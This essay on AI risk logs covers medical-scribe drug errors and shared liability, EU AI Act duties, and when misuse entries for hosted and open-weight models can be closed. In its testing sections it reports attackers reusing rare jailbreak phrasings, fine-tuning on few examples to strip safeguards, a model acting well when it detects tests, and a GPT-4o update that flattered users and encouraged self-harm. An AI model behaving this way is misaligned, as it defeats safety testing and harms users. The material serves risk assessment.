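| Left out something the physician would have included | 18% |
| Contained something nobody had discussed | 11.5% |
| Included or misattributed something by accident | 9.3% |
| Contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |

Errors involving medicines appear at almost every level of severity. One draft attributed the spouse's anxiety medication to the patient, which the physician rated 2 out of 5. Another told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan (rated 4). A third wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug (rated 5).

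These errors are in drafts, which a physician can still correct. The vendor had editing data for 960 notes, and 14.9% of them had no edits. If serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the assessed ones, about 0.8% of all notes, or 60 in the pilot, would have been left unedited with a serious error. The true number could be lower, because a physician has less reason to edit a correct note, or higher, because a physician who fixes one line may miss a wrong medicine in the next. The physicians were volunteers judging their own notes, and the scribe is now two years old, so a hospital shouldn't copy these rates into its log as if they described its own product.

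Ontario's results look worse but are harder to interpret. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* (2026) describes the auditor general's finding that approved AI scribes invented content and that 12 of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. The test used only two conversations, so it shows that the drug error is common across products but not how often any one product makes it.

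The type of error matters as much as the rate. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe working in Dutch wrote the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), which any doctor would notice. A scribe with a camera, tested in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, got only 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. But it recorded the prostate medicine dutasteride/tamsulosin as solifenacin/tamsulosin, which is also a real product, so nothing on the page would look odd.

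### A missing medicine in the log

Suppose a patient with a sore knee mentions that she takes warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting. The model's draft note omits the warfarin, and the doctor signs it. A week later, a colleague relies on the note and prescribes ibuprofen. The combination causes a serious stomach bleed.

The hazard is a model that writes a fluent note whether or not the note matches the conversation. The hazardous event is a signed note without the warfarin. A signed note that includes a medicine the patient doesn't take comes from the same hazard but needs its own entry because the controls differ. Software can catch omissions by flagging medicines that are in the transcript but not in the draft, and inventions by flagging those in the draft but not in the transcript. The second check would miss a husband's warfarin recorded as the patient's, since the word does appear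 in the transcript. Both checks can fail if the speech recognition software transcribed the name incorrectly.

For the omission, each party contributes different causes and controls:

| Party | Possible causes | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Model drops details when it summarises; a new version behaves differently | Training; stable versions; notice of changes |
| Scribe's maker | Misheard drug name; instructions that ask for a very short note | Medicine check; link from each line to the transcript; tests of every model version |
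| Hospital | Noisy room; scribe has no access to the patient's record; no time to review | Comparison with the existing medication list; audits of signed notes; training; longer appointments |
| Clinician | Says "your usual tablets" instead of the name; signs unread | Names drugs aloud; reads the draft; reports errors |

The controls also affect each other. In an invented example, a hospital has 200,000 consultations a year, and 1 draft note in 100 omits an important medicine. The maker's check catches 80% of these and clinicians catch 90% of the rest, so 40 wrong notes a year get through. Then the maker improves its check to 90%. Clinicians see fewer mistakes, become less careful, and catch only 70% of what reaches them, so the number of wrong notes rises to 60. The maker would record an improved control in its log, and only the hospital could discover that the result was worse.

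So the hospital needs evidence that clinicians read the drafts. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, the Ontario audit proposed that clinicians confirm they have reviewed a note before it becomes final. This would create a record, but a tired doctor can tick a box without reading the note. Comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings would take longer but would give the hospital an error rate for its log.

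The residual risk mostly ends up with the hospital. NHS England warns that liability may default to the hospital trust if nobody can show that another party is liable or if the supplier lacks sufficient cover, because the trust can't delegate its duty of care. The trust therefore accepts a risk that partly depends on a model it has no contract for and can't inspect.

### What the scribe's maker can't see

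The product's maker can read the model's output but usually can't examine its training data or find out how the provider tested it on drug names or on British accents in transcripts. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a trial in one medical group, notes that proprietary models make independent safety validation difficult, so users have to rely on measurements of the output.

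The provider may also change the components around the model. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) lists those that can sit between a model and its user, including hidden instructions, content filters, memory, and compression that makes the model cheaper to run. Different organisations control different components, and each can usually see only its own. Neumann and Singh call the accumulated effects of these components a "cascade".

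In one example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a model writes its response on that basis. A passing complaint ends up as a formal report, although each component did roughly what its owner intended.

Something similar could happen to a medical note. Suppose the provider adds a filter against drug abuse, and the maker instructs the model to leave out anything uncertain. The filter makes the model more cautious about methadone, so it treats the patient's dose as uncertain and omits it. Neither party has tested the filter and the instructions together, because the provider tested only that the filter blocks abuse, and the maker confirmed that the instructions work before the filter was added.

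Neumann and Singh argue convincingly that separate tests can miss combined effects, though their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. They recommend audits that trace data through the whole chain. They point out that publishing a model's weights would only partly help, because the software around the model can remain hidden.

The provider, by contrast, can examine the model but may not know that a particular answer became part of a medical record, or that a patient later bled.

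### When the provider updates or withdraws the model

After a model update, the hazard stays in the log, but the evidence attached to it becomes less reliable. The maker tested the old model, and the new one may respond differently to the same instructions. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found variations between language models given identical prompts.

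The maker should therefore mark its old test results as out of date, repeat the tests, revise its safety case and tell every hospital. Each hospital then has to decide whether its own controls are still enough. None of this happens if the maker doesn't know about the update.

Testing may not quickly show whether a new model makes more errors than the old one. Suppose the old model omitted an important medicine from 1% of drafts and the new one omits it from 1.5%. In 1,000 drafts from each, the maker would expect 10 errors and 15, a difference that could easily be chance. The maker would need about 7,700 drafts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change with the usual statistical test. A hospital with 200,000 consultations a year would have 1,000 more faulty drafts each year.

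If the provider withdraws the model, the maker has to move to another by the provider's deadline. If the provider gives 60 days' notice and testing takes 45, hospitals would have about two weeks to review the results. The log should already have an entry for this, with a tested replacement or a plan to return to typed notes.

Withdrawing a model also makes old accidents harder to investigate. If the patient's bleed comes to light a year later, nobody can run the old model again to see whether it tends to leave out warfarin. The log therefore needs to record which model version, instructions and checks were in use on each date. Keeping the transcript and draft would also help, but the hospital has to weigh that against the patient's privacy.

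### How EU law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act does place duties on the model's provider. It doesn't govern a hospital in England, but a maker that sells the same scribe in Ireland has to deal with it.

Under Article 53, the provider must give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. An annex sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers can protect trade secrets, and most open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. Signatories to the Code of Practice's transparency chapter also agree to answer downstream providers' requests for further information they need, normally within 14 days.

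This would help the scribe's maker somewhat, but the annex doesn't require error rates for particular tasks, so the provider may never have measured how often the model drops medicines from summaries. The provider must keep its documentation up to date, but Article 53 sets no notice period for changes to the model.

Article 25 deals with high-risk AI systems, which include medical devices that need an outside assessment. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. Once they do, another company or a hospital will take over the provider's responsibility for a system if it does any of these things:

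- puts its own name on a high-risk system, unless a contract allocates the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A hospital could fall under the third case without realising it. Suppose it buys a scribe that only summarises, then adds a template that makes the scribe include a likely diagnosis in every note. If that made the scribe a high-risk system, the hospital could become its provider. The original maker would normally have to cooperate and share information, but not if it had clearly ruled out such a change, which it could do in the product's terms. The hospital could then have to meet a provider's duties without the maker's documents.

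Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information and technical access that the provider needs. For the warfarin entry, this is the most important contract because it could require notice of updates. England may get a similar requirement for contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers, though these wouldn't bind the model's provider. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations in September, and HTN reports that it wants these contracts to set out each side's risk controls. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*.

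A company that modifies a model can become the provider of the model itself. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use an indicative threshold for this of one third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose the product's maker trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 40,000 consultations, or about 100 million tokens (word fragments). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that takes 6 × 10^19 operations. If the original model took 3 × 10^25, the threshold is 10^25, about 170,000 times what the maker used.

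The maker therefore doesn't become the model's provider. For most purposes that is sensible, because a small company shouldn't have to document a large model just for training it on some medical vocabulary. But a little training can change how a model handles drug names, and the original provider's documents describe the model before that training. Article 53 doesn't require anyone to document the modified version. Even above the threshold, the maker's duties would cover only the modification.

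### Three ways to choose an owner

*Our response to the National Commission recommendations*, from England's health safety investigators, HSSIB, says that managing AI's safety implications "is not the responsibility of any one organisation". That is true of the task as a whole, but a log entry is likely to be neglected if everyone is responsible for it. Whoever keeps the log could choose an owner by asking who causes the hazard, who can control it, or who sees the context in which it does harm.

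| Hazard | By cause | By control | By context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model omits a medicine from a correct transcript | Model provider | Scribe's maker, through its check | Hospital |
| Clinicians sign drafts unread | Clinicians | Hospital, which sets workloads | Hospital |
| An update makes notes worse | Model provider | Model provider | Hospital sees the notes but not the update |
| A filter and the maker's instructions together remove a dose | Neither company alone | Each company controls half | Hospital sees only the missing dose |
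| The same small error recurs across thousands of products | Model provider, if anyone traces it | Model provider | Nobody |

Assigning each hazard to whoever causes it seems fair, and it gives companies a reason to avoid creating hazards. This works when someone can trace the fault. In a cascade, the cause may be a combination of events, and the entry would have no owner while two companies argued about it. The party at fault may also be poorly placed to fix the problem. For example, a clinician who signs notes unread because appointments last ten minutes can't lengthen the appointments.

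Ownership by control is more practical because the owner can act on the hazard. It also allows one hazard to have several controls with different owners, as the pump's entry did. But the party with control may not know about a problem. The model's provider could retrain a model that omits warfarin, but it won't if nobody reports the omissions. A provider could also avoid ownership by giving up control, for example by publishing the weights and leaving every later decision to users.

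Ownership by context assigns the hazard to whoever can judge its severity. A hospital knows that a missing blood thinner is more dangerous than a missing vitamin, and it can see what happens to patients. Responsibility in England now works roughly this way. But the hospital can't repair the model, so it can mainly add checks or stop using the scribe. The Commission had the same worry about frontline staff, who could be "left carrying the full weight" of responsibility after deployment.

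The best default seems to be that the party that controls a mitigation owns it, provided that the other parties have a duty to inform that owner. The hospital would report wrong notes to the maker, the maker would pass on to the provider those that appear to come from the model, and the provider would announce changes before making them. The hospital would still accept the residual risk to its own patients. The maker is probably the best owner for combined effects, because it chose the model and can test the assembled product, even though it can't see every component.

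### Errors too small for any one log

The last row of the table is harder to assign. Suppose a model contributes to one serious medicine error in every 50,000 signed notes, and 500 hospitals, using scribes from various makers, each sign 20,000 notes a year. The model would contribute to about 200 serious errors a year. An average hospital would expect 0.4, so about two thirds of hospitals would see none and about 6% would see two or more. A hospital with one error could reasonably record it as a one-off, and the maker of a scribe used in ten hospitals would see about four a year.

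Some errors could harm a population without noticeably harming any individual patient. A model might habitually shorten "two or three glasses of wine most nights" to "drinks socially". A doctor who knows the patient may not mind. But if thousands of products used the model, health officials who relied on the records would underestimate how much people drink, and might fund too few services. This harm doesn't fit naturally in a hospital's log because it happens outside the hospital. Like a chatbot's wrong dose, it probably wouldn't count as a systemic risk under the AI Act either.

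The model's provider could fix both problems once it knew about them, but somebody first has to combine the reports. NHS England already asks hospitals to report safety concerns through local systems that feed a national database of patient safety events. Reports about medical devices also go to the MHRA, but many scribes may now fall outside that route. A national team could look for errors that recur across products if each report included the underlying model and its version. Hospitals can't supply those details unless the scribe's maker discloses them and records them with every note.

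## Closing an entry for hosted and published models

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, as the language model behind a medical scribe usually does, so the provider can change it or switch it off. A provider can also publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers, so that anyone can download the model and run it privately. Both kinds need an entry for misuse, such as criminals using the model to write working attack code. Closing an entry conventionally requires finished mitigations and a risk owner who accepts the remaining risk. With published weights, the owner has only one real chance to make that decision, before release, because the provider can't change or switch off downloaded copies.

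### Grounds for closing a misuse entry

| Ground | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is gone | Provider replaces the model with one that lacks the ability | Only possible before publication |
| The model can't do it | Tests cover the tools and computing power on offer | Tests must also cover whatever strangers could add or change |
| Someone accepts the residual risk | Owner can later withdraw acceptance and tighten the safeguards | Owner can regret the decision but not reverse it |
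| Someone else takes over the risk | A customer agrees to manage its own use | Most people who download the model have agreed to nothing specific |
| The model retires | Provider switches it off and deletes the weights | Copies keep running |

Eliminating a hazard works best before the model has learned anything dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material on biological threats out of a model's training data. This took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering would probably help less with attack code, because people who defend computer systems need much of the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats hacking as an open question for this method.

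Acceptance and transfer are weaker grounds for closing an entry. Ziosi and colleagues exclude both from their definition of risk mitigation because neither reduces harm. Transfer is especially doubtful for published weights. A licence can forbid hacking, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that such restrictions often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads it again. They also consider it unsettled who is responsible when a modified model causes harm.

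The remaining way to close an entry is to prove that the model can't do the dangerous thing, or at least that its safeguards prevent it. Most of the evidence for this consists of tests in which nothing went wrong.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a provider sends its hosted model 10,000 requests for attack code, and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

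*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

That is about 3 in 10,000. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to systems trained by reinforcement learning. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives a quick approximation.

The next step is to multiply the failure rate by the number of requests, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does to estimate failures at the scale of real use:

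| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible in a billion similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |

The 300,000 is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. The 10,000 tests can't distinguish between the two, so a risk owner who closes the entry accepts any number up to 300,000.

A clean test result still provides some evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much it should change a reviewer's mind. Suppose the reviewer thinks a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%. If the model then passes all 520 prompts in a test set, the reviewer should put the chance of the higher rate at only about 7%. If the choice is instead between 1 failure in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers the chance of the higher rate from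 50% to just 44%. A set of this size can therefore support closing an entry for a common failure, but it provides little evidence about a rare one.

### When the bound doesn't apply

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that later requests resemble them. For a misuse entry, both assumptions are shaky.

If the 10,000 tests are 100 prompts sent 100 times each, the provider may have learned little more than it would from 100 tests, which raises the ceiling back towards 3%. Published results are often hard to convert into a number of independent tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once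 in 5 to 30 attempts. Those counts can't go straight into the formula. A "0%" reported without counts is even harder to use, because it might be rounded.

Attackers also don't pick requests at random. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past the safeguards. Ten thousand random tests would miss it 99% of the time. An attacker who finds it, perhaps after weeks of trying, can use it for every later request and post it online. The failure rate among those requests is close to 100%, even though the provider's calculation was correct for random requests.

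A model that recognises tests causes a similar problem. Kaur points out that if the model makes one strategic choice to behave well whenever it detects a test, all the results depend on that choice. Ten thousand more refusals would mostly result from the same choice.

Skilled attack teams can provide better evidence. Kaur gives the example of a team that breaks into unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. One failed campaign by that team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts testing for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But the provider has to know both percentages, because a team that breaks into acceptable and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence when it fails, however high its success rate.

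*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers something closer to a closure rule. Testers stop once they can bound the probability that the next input will reveal a failure they haven't seen, and that bound is below a limit set in advance. This is a sensible way to decide that a round of testing is finished. It still requires independent inputs from one fixed distribution, so it can't cover an attacker who later invents a new approach.

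*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that people may treat statistical certificates of this kind as unconditional safety claims, although the certificates depend on modelling assumptions that audits don't test. An entry that relies on one should therefore list the assumptions next to the number. If the entry says "Below 3 in 10,000 for single English requests, no tools, January 2026", a later reviewer can check those conditions against how people use the model by then.

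### What reopens an entry while the weights stay the same

A provider might reasonably think that an unchanged model needs no new decision. Cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest otherwise.

Better elicitation can reveal behaviour that a model already had. For example, simulating one of the incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating brought out a recklessness in Claude Mythos 5 that pre-release tests had missed.

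New tools can supply what a model lacks. The model that O'Brien and colleagues built to lack knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. An entry closed because the model lacks certain knowledge would therefore have to be reopened when the provider adds web search. It's less clear how well such a model would find the right documents by itself, and Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

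More computing power at the time of use can have a similar effect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that letting models produce more text while working on a problem raised scores substantially, though the gains varied widely between benchmarks. Where extra computing power brought little, the result applied only to the set-up tested, and other tools or ways of dividing the work might have brought more. A capability test result should be recorded with the test's budget, because a model that fails after an hour might succeed after a week.

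People find new attacks too often for a provider to reopen an entry for each one. In a 2025 competition that Ziosi and colleagues describe, members of the public found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. A provider could instead group attacks by method and reopen the entry only when a method defeats a safeguard that the last decision relied on.

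Rival models can raise or lower the risk. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which gave both outside researchers and attackers a near-frontier model to study. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, where the closed model's provider can't see them doing it. But if criminals can already get the same help from R1, a hosted model with filters adds less to the danger. The risk owner has to decide which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between phishing emails and attack code.

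The world around the model changes too. The scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September 2026 didn't clearly belong under either of its weapons entries. Changes can also reduce the risk, and the same model would be less dangerous if companies that make DNA to order had to check every sequence. Tse and colleagues include this kind of resilience in their risk thresholds, so a model can cross a threshold in one society but not in another.

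The provider of a hosted model decides whether to add tools or computing power, and can repeat its tests first. Once weights are published, users make those choices and the publisher can't retest before each change. It would therefore be safer to assess a published model as if users already had search, a large budget and the best known attacks. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend judging the model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it, and using a lower capability threshold than for a hosted model.

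### After the weights are public

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have removed its own download page and published a corrected version, but it could not have changed the existing copies.

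The publisher of a downloadable model can't monitor its use, because the model runs on other people's computers and the publisher never sees the requests. The publisher can supply filters with the weights, which help honest users avoid accidents, but anyone who wants to misuse the model can turn them off. Updates reach only the people who choose to install them, and while a company may want the safer model, a criminal has a reason to keep the old one.

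The refusals trained into the model are then the main barrier, but a weak one. People can further train a published model on their own examples, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo protections designed to resist such training. Filtering the original training data works better. Casper and colleagues cite filtered models that withstood thousands of steps of further training, but point out that even this much training might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars. One capable group can also remove the safeguards and upload the result for attackers who lack the skill to do it themselves.

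Treating published weights as a special case is open to two objections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting publication is the wrong focus, because many companies let customers further train their hosted models, and researchers have removed safeguards that way. That is a fair reason to keep an entry open for those services, but the two cases still differ because a host can inspect the training examples, close the account and withdraw the service. A better objection is that the largest models need expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues think this concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers, which should lower the estimate for amateurs, at least until a careless company rents out an unprotected copy.

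Few controls work after a model's weights are published, so the decision to publish needs unusually strong evidence. A developer should first try to remove its own safeguards and then test what the model can do. Casper and colleagues found only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests beforehand. Developers can also delay publishing the weights, since they can't reverse that step. The Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first gave selected security partners controlled access to its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. It then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

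If a published model later turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, Tse and colleagues say the response has to shift to the "ecosystem". In the attack-code example, software companies would fix the flaws that the model is good at finding, websites would remove modified copies, and firms that rent out computing power would check their customers. These steps can reduce harm, but the publisher doesn't control any of them. In its log, the publisher should name the organisations it is relying on and record whether they have agreed to act.

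### Security, monitoring and retirement under the EU Code

Under the Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues, signatories must protect a model against theft until they publish its weights or securely delete them. Publication ends the need for protection because anyone can then download the weights. A company that switches off a hosted model but keeps its weights on a server must still protect them, so the theft entry should stay open after the service ends.

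The Code also exempts a model from these security duties if a more capable one is already available for download. A rival's release can therefore end a company's duty to protect its own model. Closing the theft entry doesn't close the misuse entry, though, because the weaker model can still write attack code and may do so for people who never download the stronger one.

Monitoring instead runs from the model's release until its "retirement" from being made available on the market. For a hosted model, that is the day the provider stops offering it. For published weights, the date is unclear, because a company can delete its download page while dozens of other sites still offer copies. The Code's definition doesn't specify whether those copies count. If they don't, monitoring could end while people are still using the model, but if they do, the company's duty might never end, even if it stopped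 working on the model years earlier.

The second reading better fits the purpose of monitoring, and it needn't be very burdensome. The Code's examples include watching software repositories, known malware and public forums, none of which requires access to users' conversations. A company could do this for all its old models at once. It must already keep certain documentation on each model for at least ten years after release.

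The Code also tells signatories to withdraw or recall a model if necessary to keep its risks acceptable. For published weights, that would stop the company from distributing new copies but wouldn't retrieve existing ones.

### Why close anything?

Closing entries makes a log much more useful, even though a decision to close one can go out of date in many ways and leaving every entry open would be easier to defend after an accident. Suppose a log holds 300 entries, and six need a repair this month. If all 300 have the status "open", a manager has to read the whole list to find the six. The problem grows every year because old entries never leave the list. Closing an entry also requires a named person to make a decision that everyone could put off if it stayed open.

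But closing an entry can give false comfort. Ziosi and colleagues warn that easily undone safeguards can create unjustified confidence and lead to deployment decisions that the evidence doesn't support. At least three approaches keep most of the benefits of closure with less of this risk.

**Dated acceptance.** The risk owner accepts the risk until a set date or until one of several listed conditions is met. This suits hosted models because the provider can still act when the acceptance expires. The date should depend on whichever assumption will fail first. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. If an owner accepts a risk for a year because criminals have no equally capable model without filters, that reason will probably stop being true before the year ends. Renewals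 can become a formality, so each one should require new test results or a written reason for not repeating the tests.

**Closure for one version or deployment.** A provider could close the attack-code entry for a small chatbot that can't run programs and leave it open for an agent that can. Each decision would match what the testers examined. But four versions in five products would give 20 decisions for a single risk, and attackers can choose the weakest combination. The provider should keep all 20 under one entry, where somebody looks at the total. Tse and colleagues similarly point out that small increases across successive releases can add up, even if each looks acceptable alone. For published weights, the provider can't list the deployments.

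A "monitored" status means that no work is under way but someone is watching. It is the most accurate description of many entries, but also the easiest to abuse. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, monitoring detects problems but reduces risk only if somebody acts on what it finds. Its signals can also become less reliable as users and models change. An entry should qualify only if it names the signal, the person who checks it and what that person will do, because otherwise it is still open and there is just less pressure to fix it.

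For the attack-code example, a combination seems best (the details are invented):

| Field | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Accepted until 1 March 2027, for the chatbot without tools | Publication approved on 1 December 2026; misuse entry "monitored" |
| Evidence | 10,000 clean independent tests; two failed attack campaigns | Tests after the developer removed its own safeguards |
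| Reopens if | Provider adds tools or computing power; a new method defeats the filters; a similar model appears for download | Modified copies spread on public sites; investigators link the model to an attack |
| Provider can then | Tighten filters, suspend accounts, switch the model off | Warn software companies, ask sites to remove copies, delay its next release |

The entry for the published model could eventually close because the model is obsolete. Once a much better model is free to download, few criminals will bother with the old one, and monitoring for its misuse achieves little. The total danger may well have increased by then, so whoever closes the entry should name the newer model in the closing note and record whether that model's publisher keeps an entry for the same risk.
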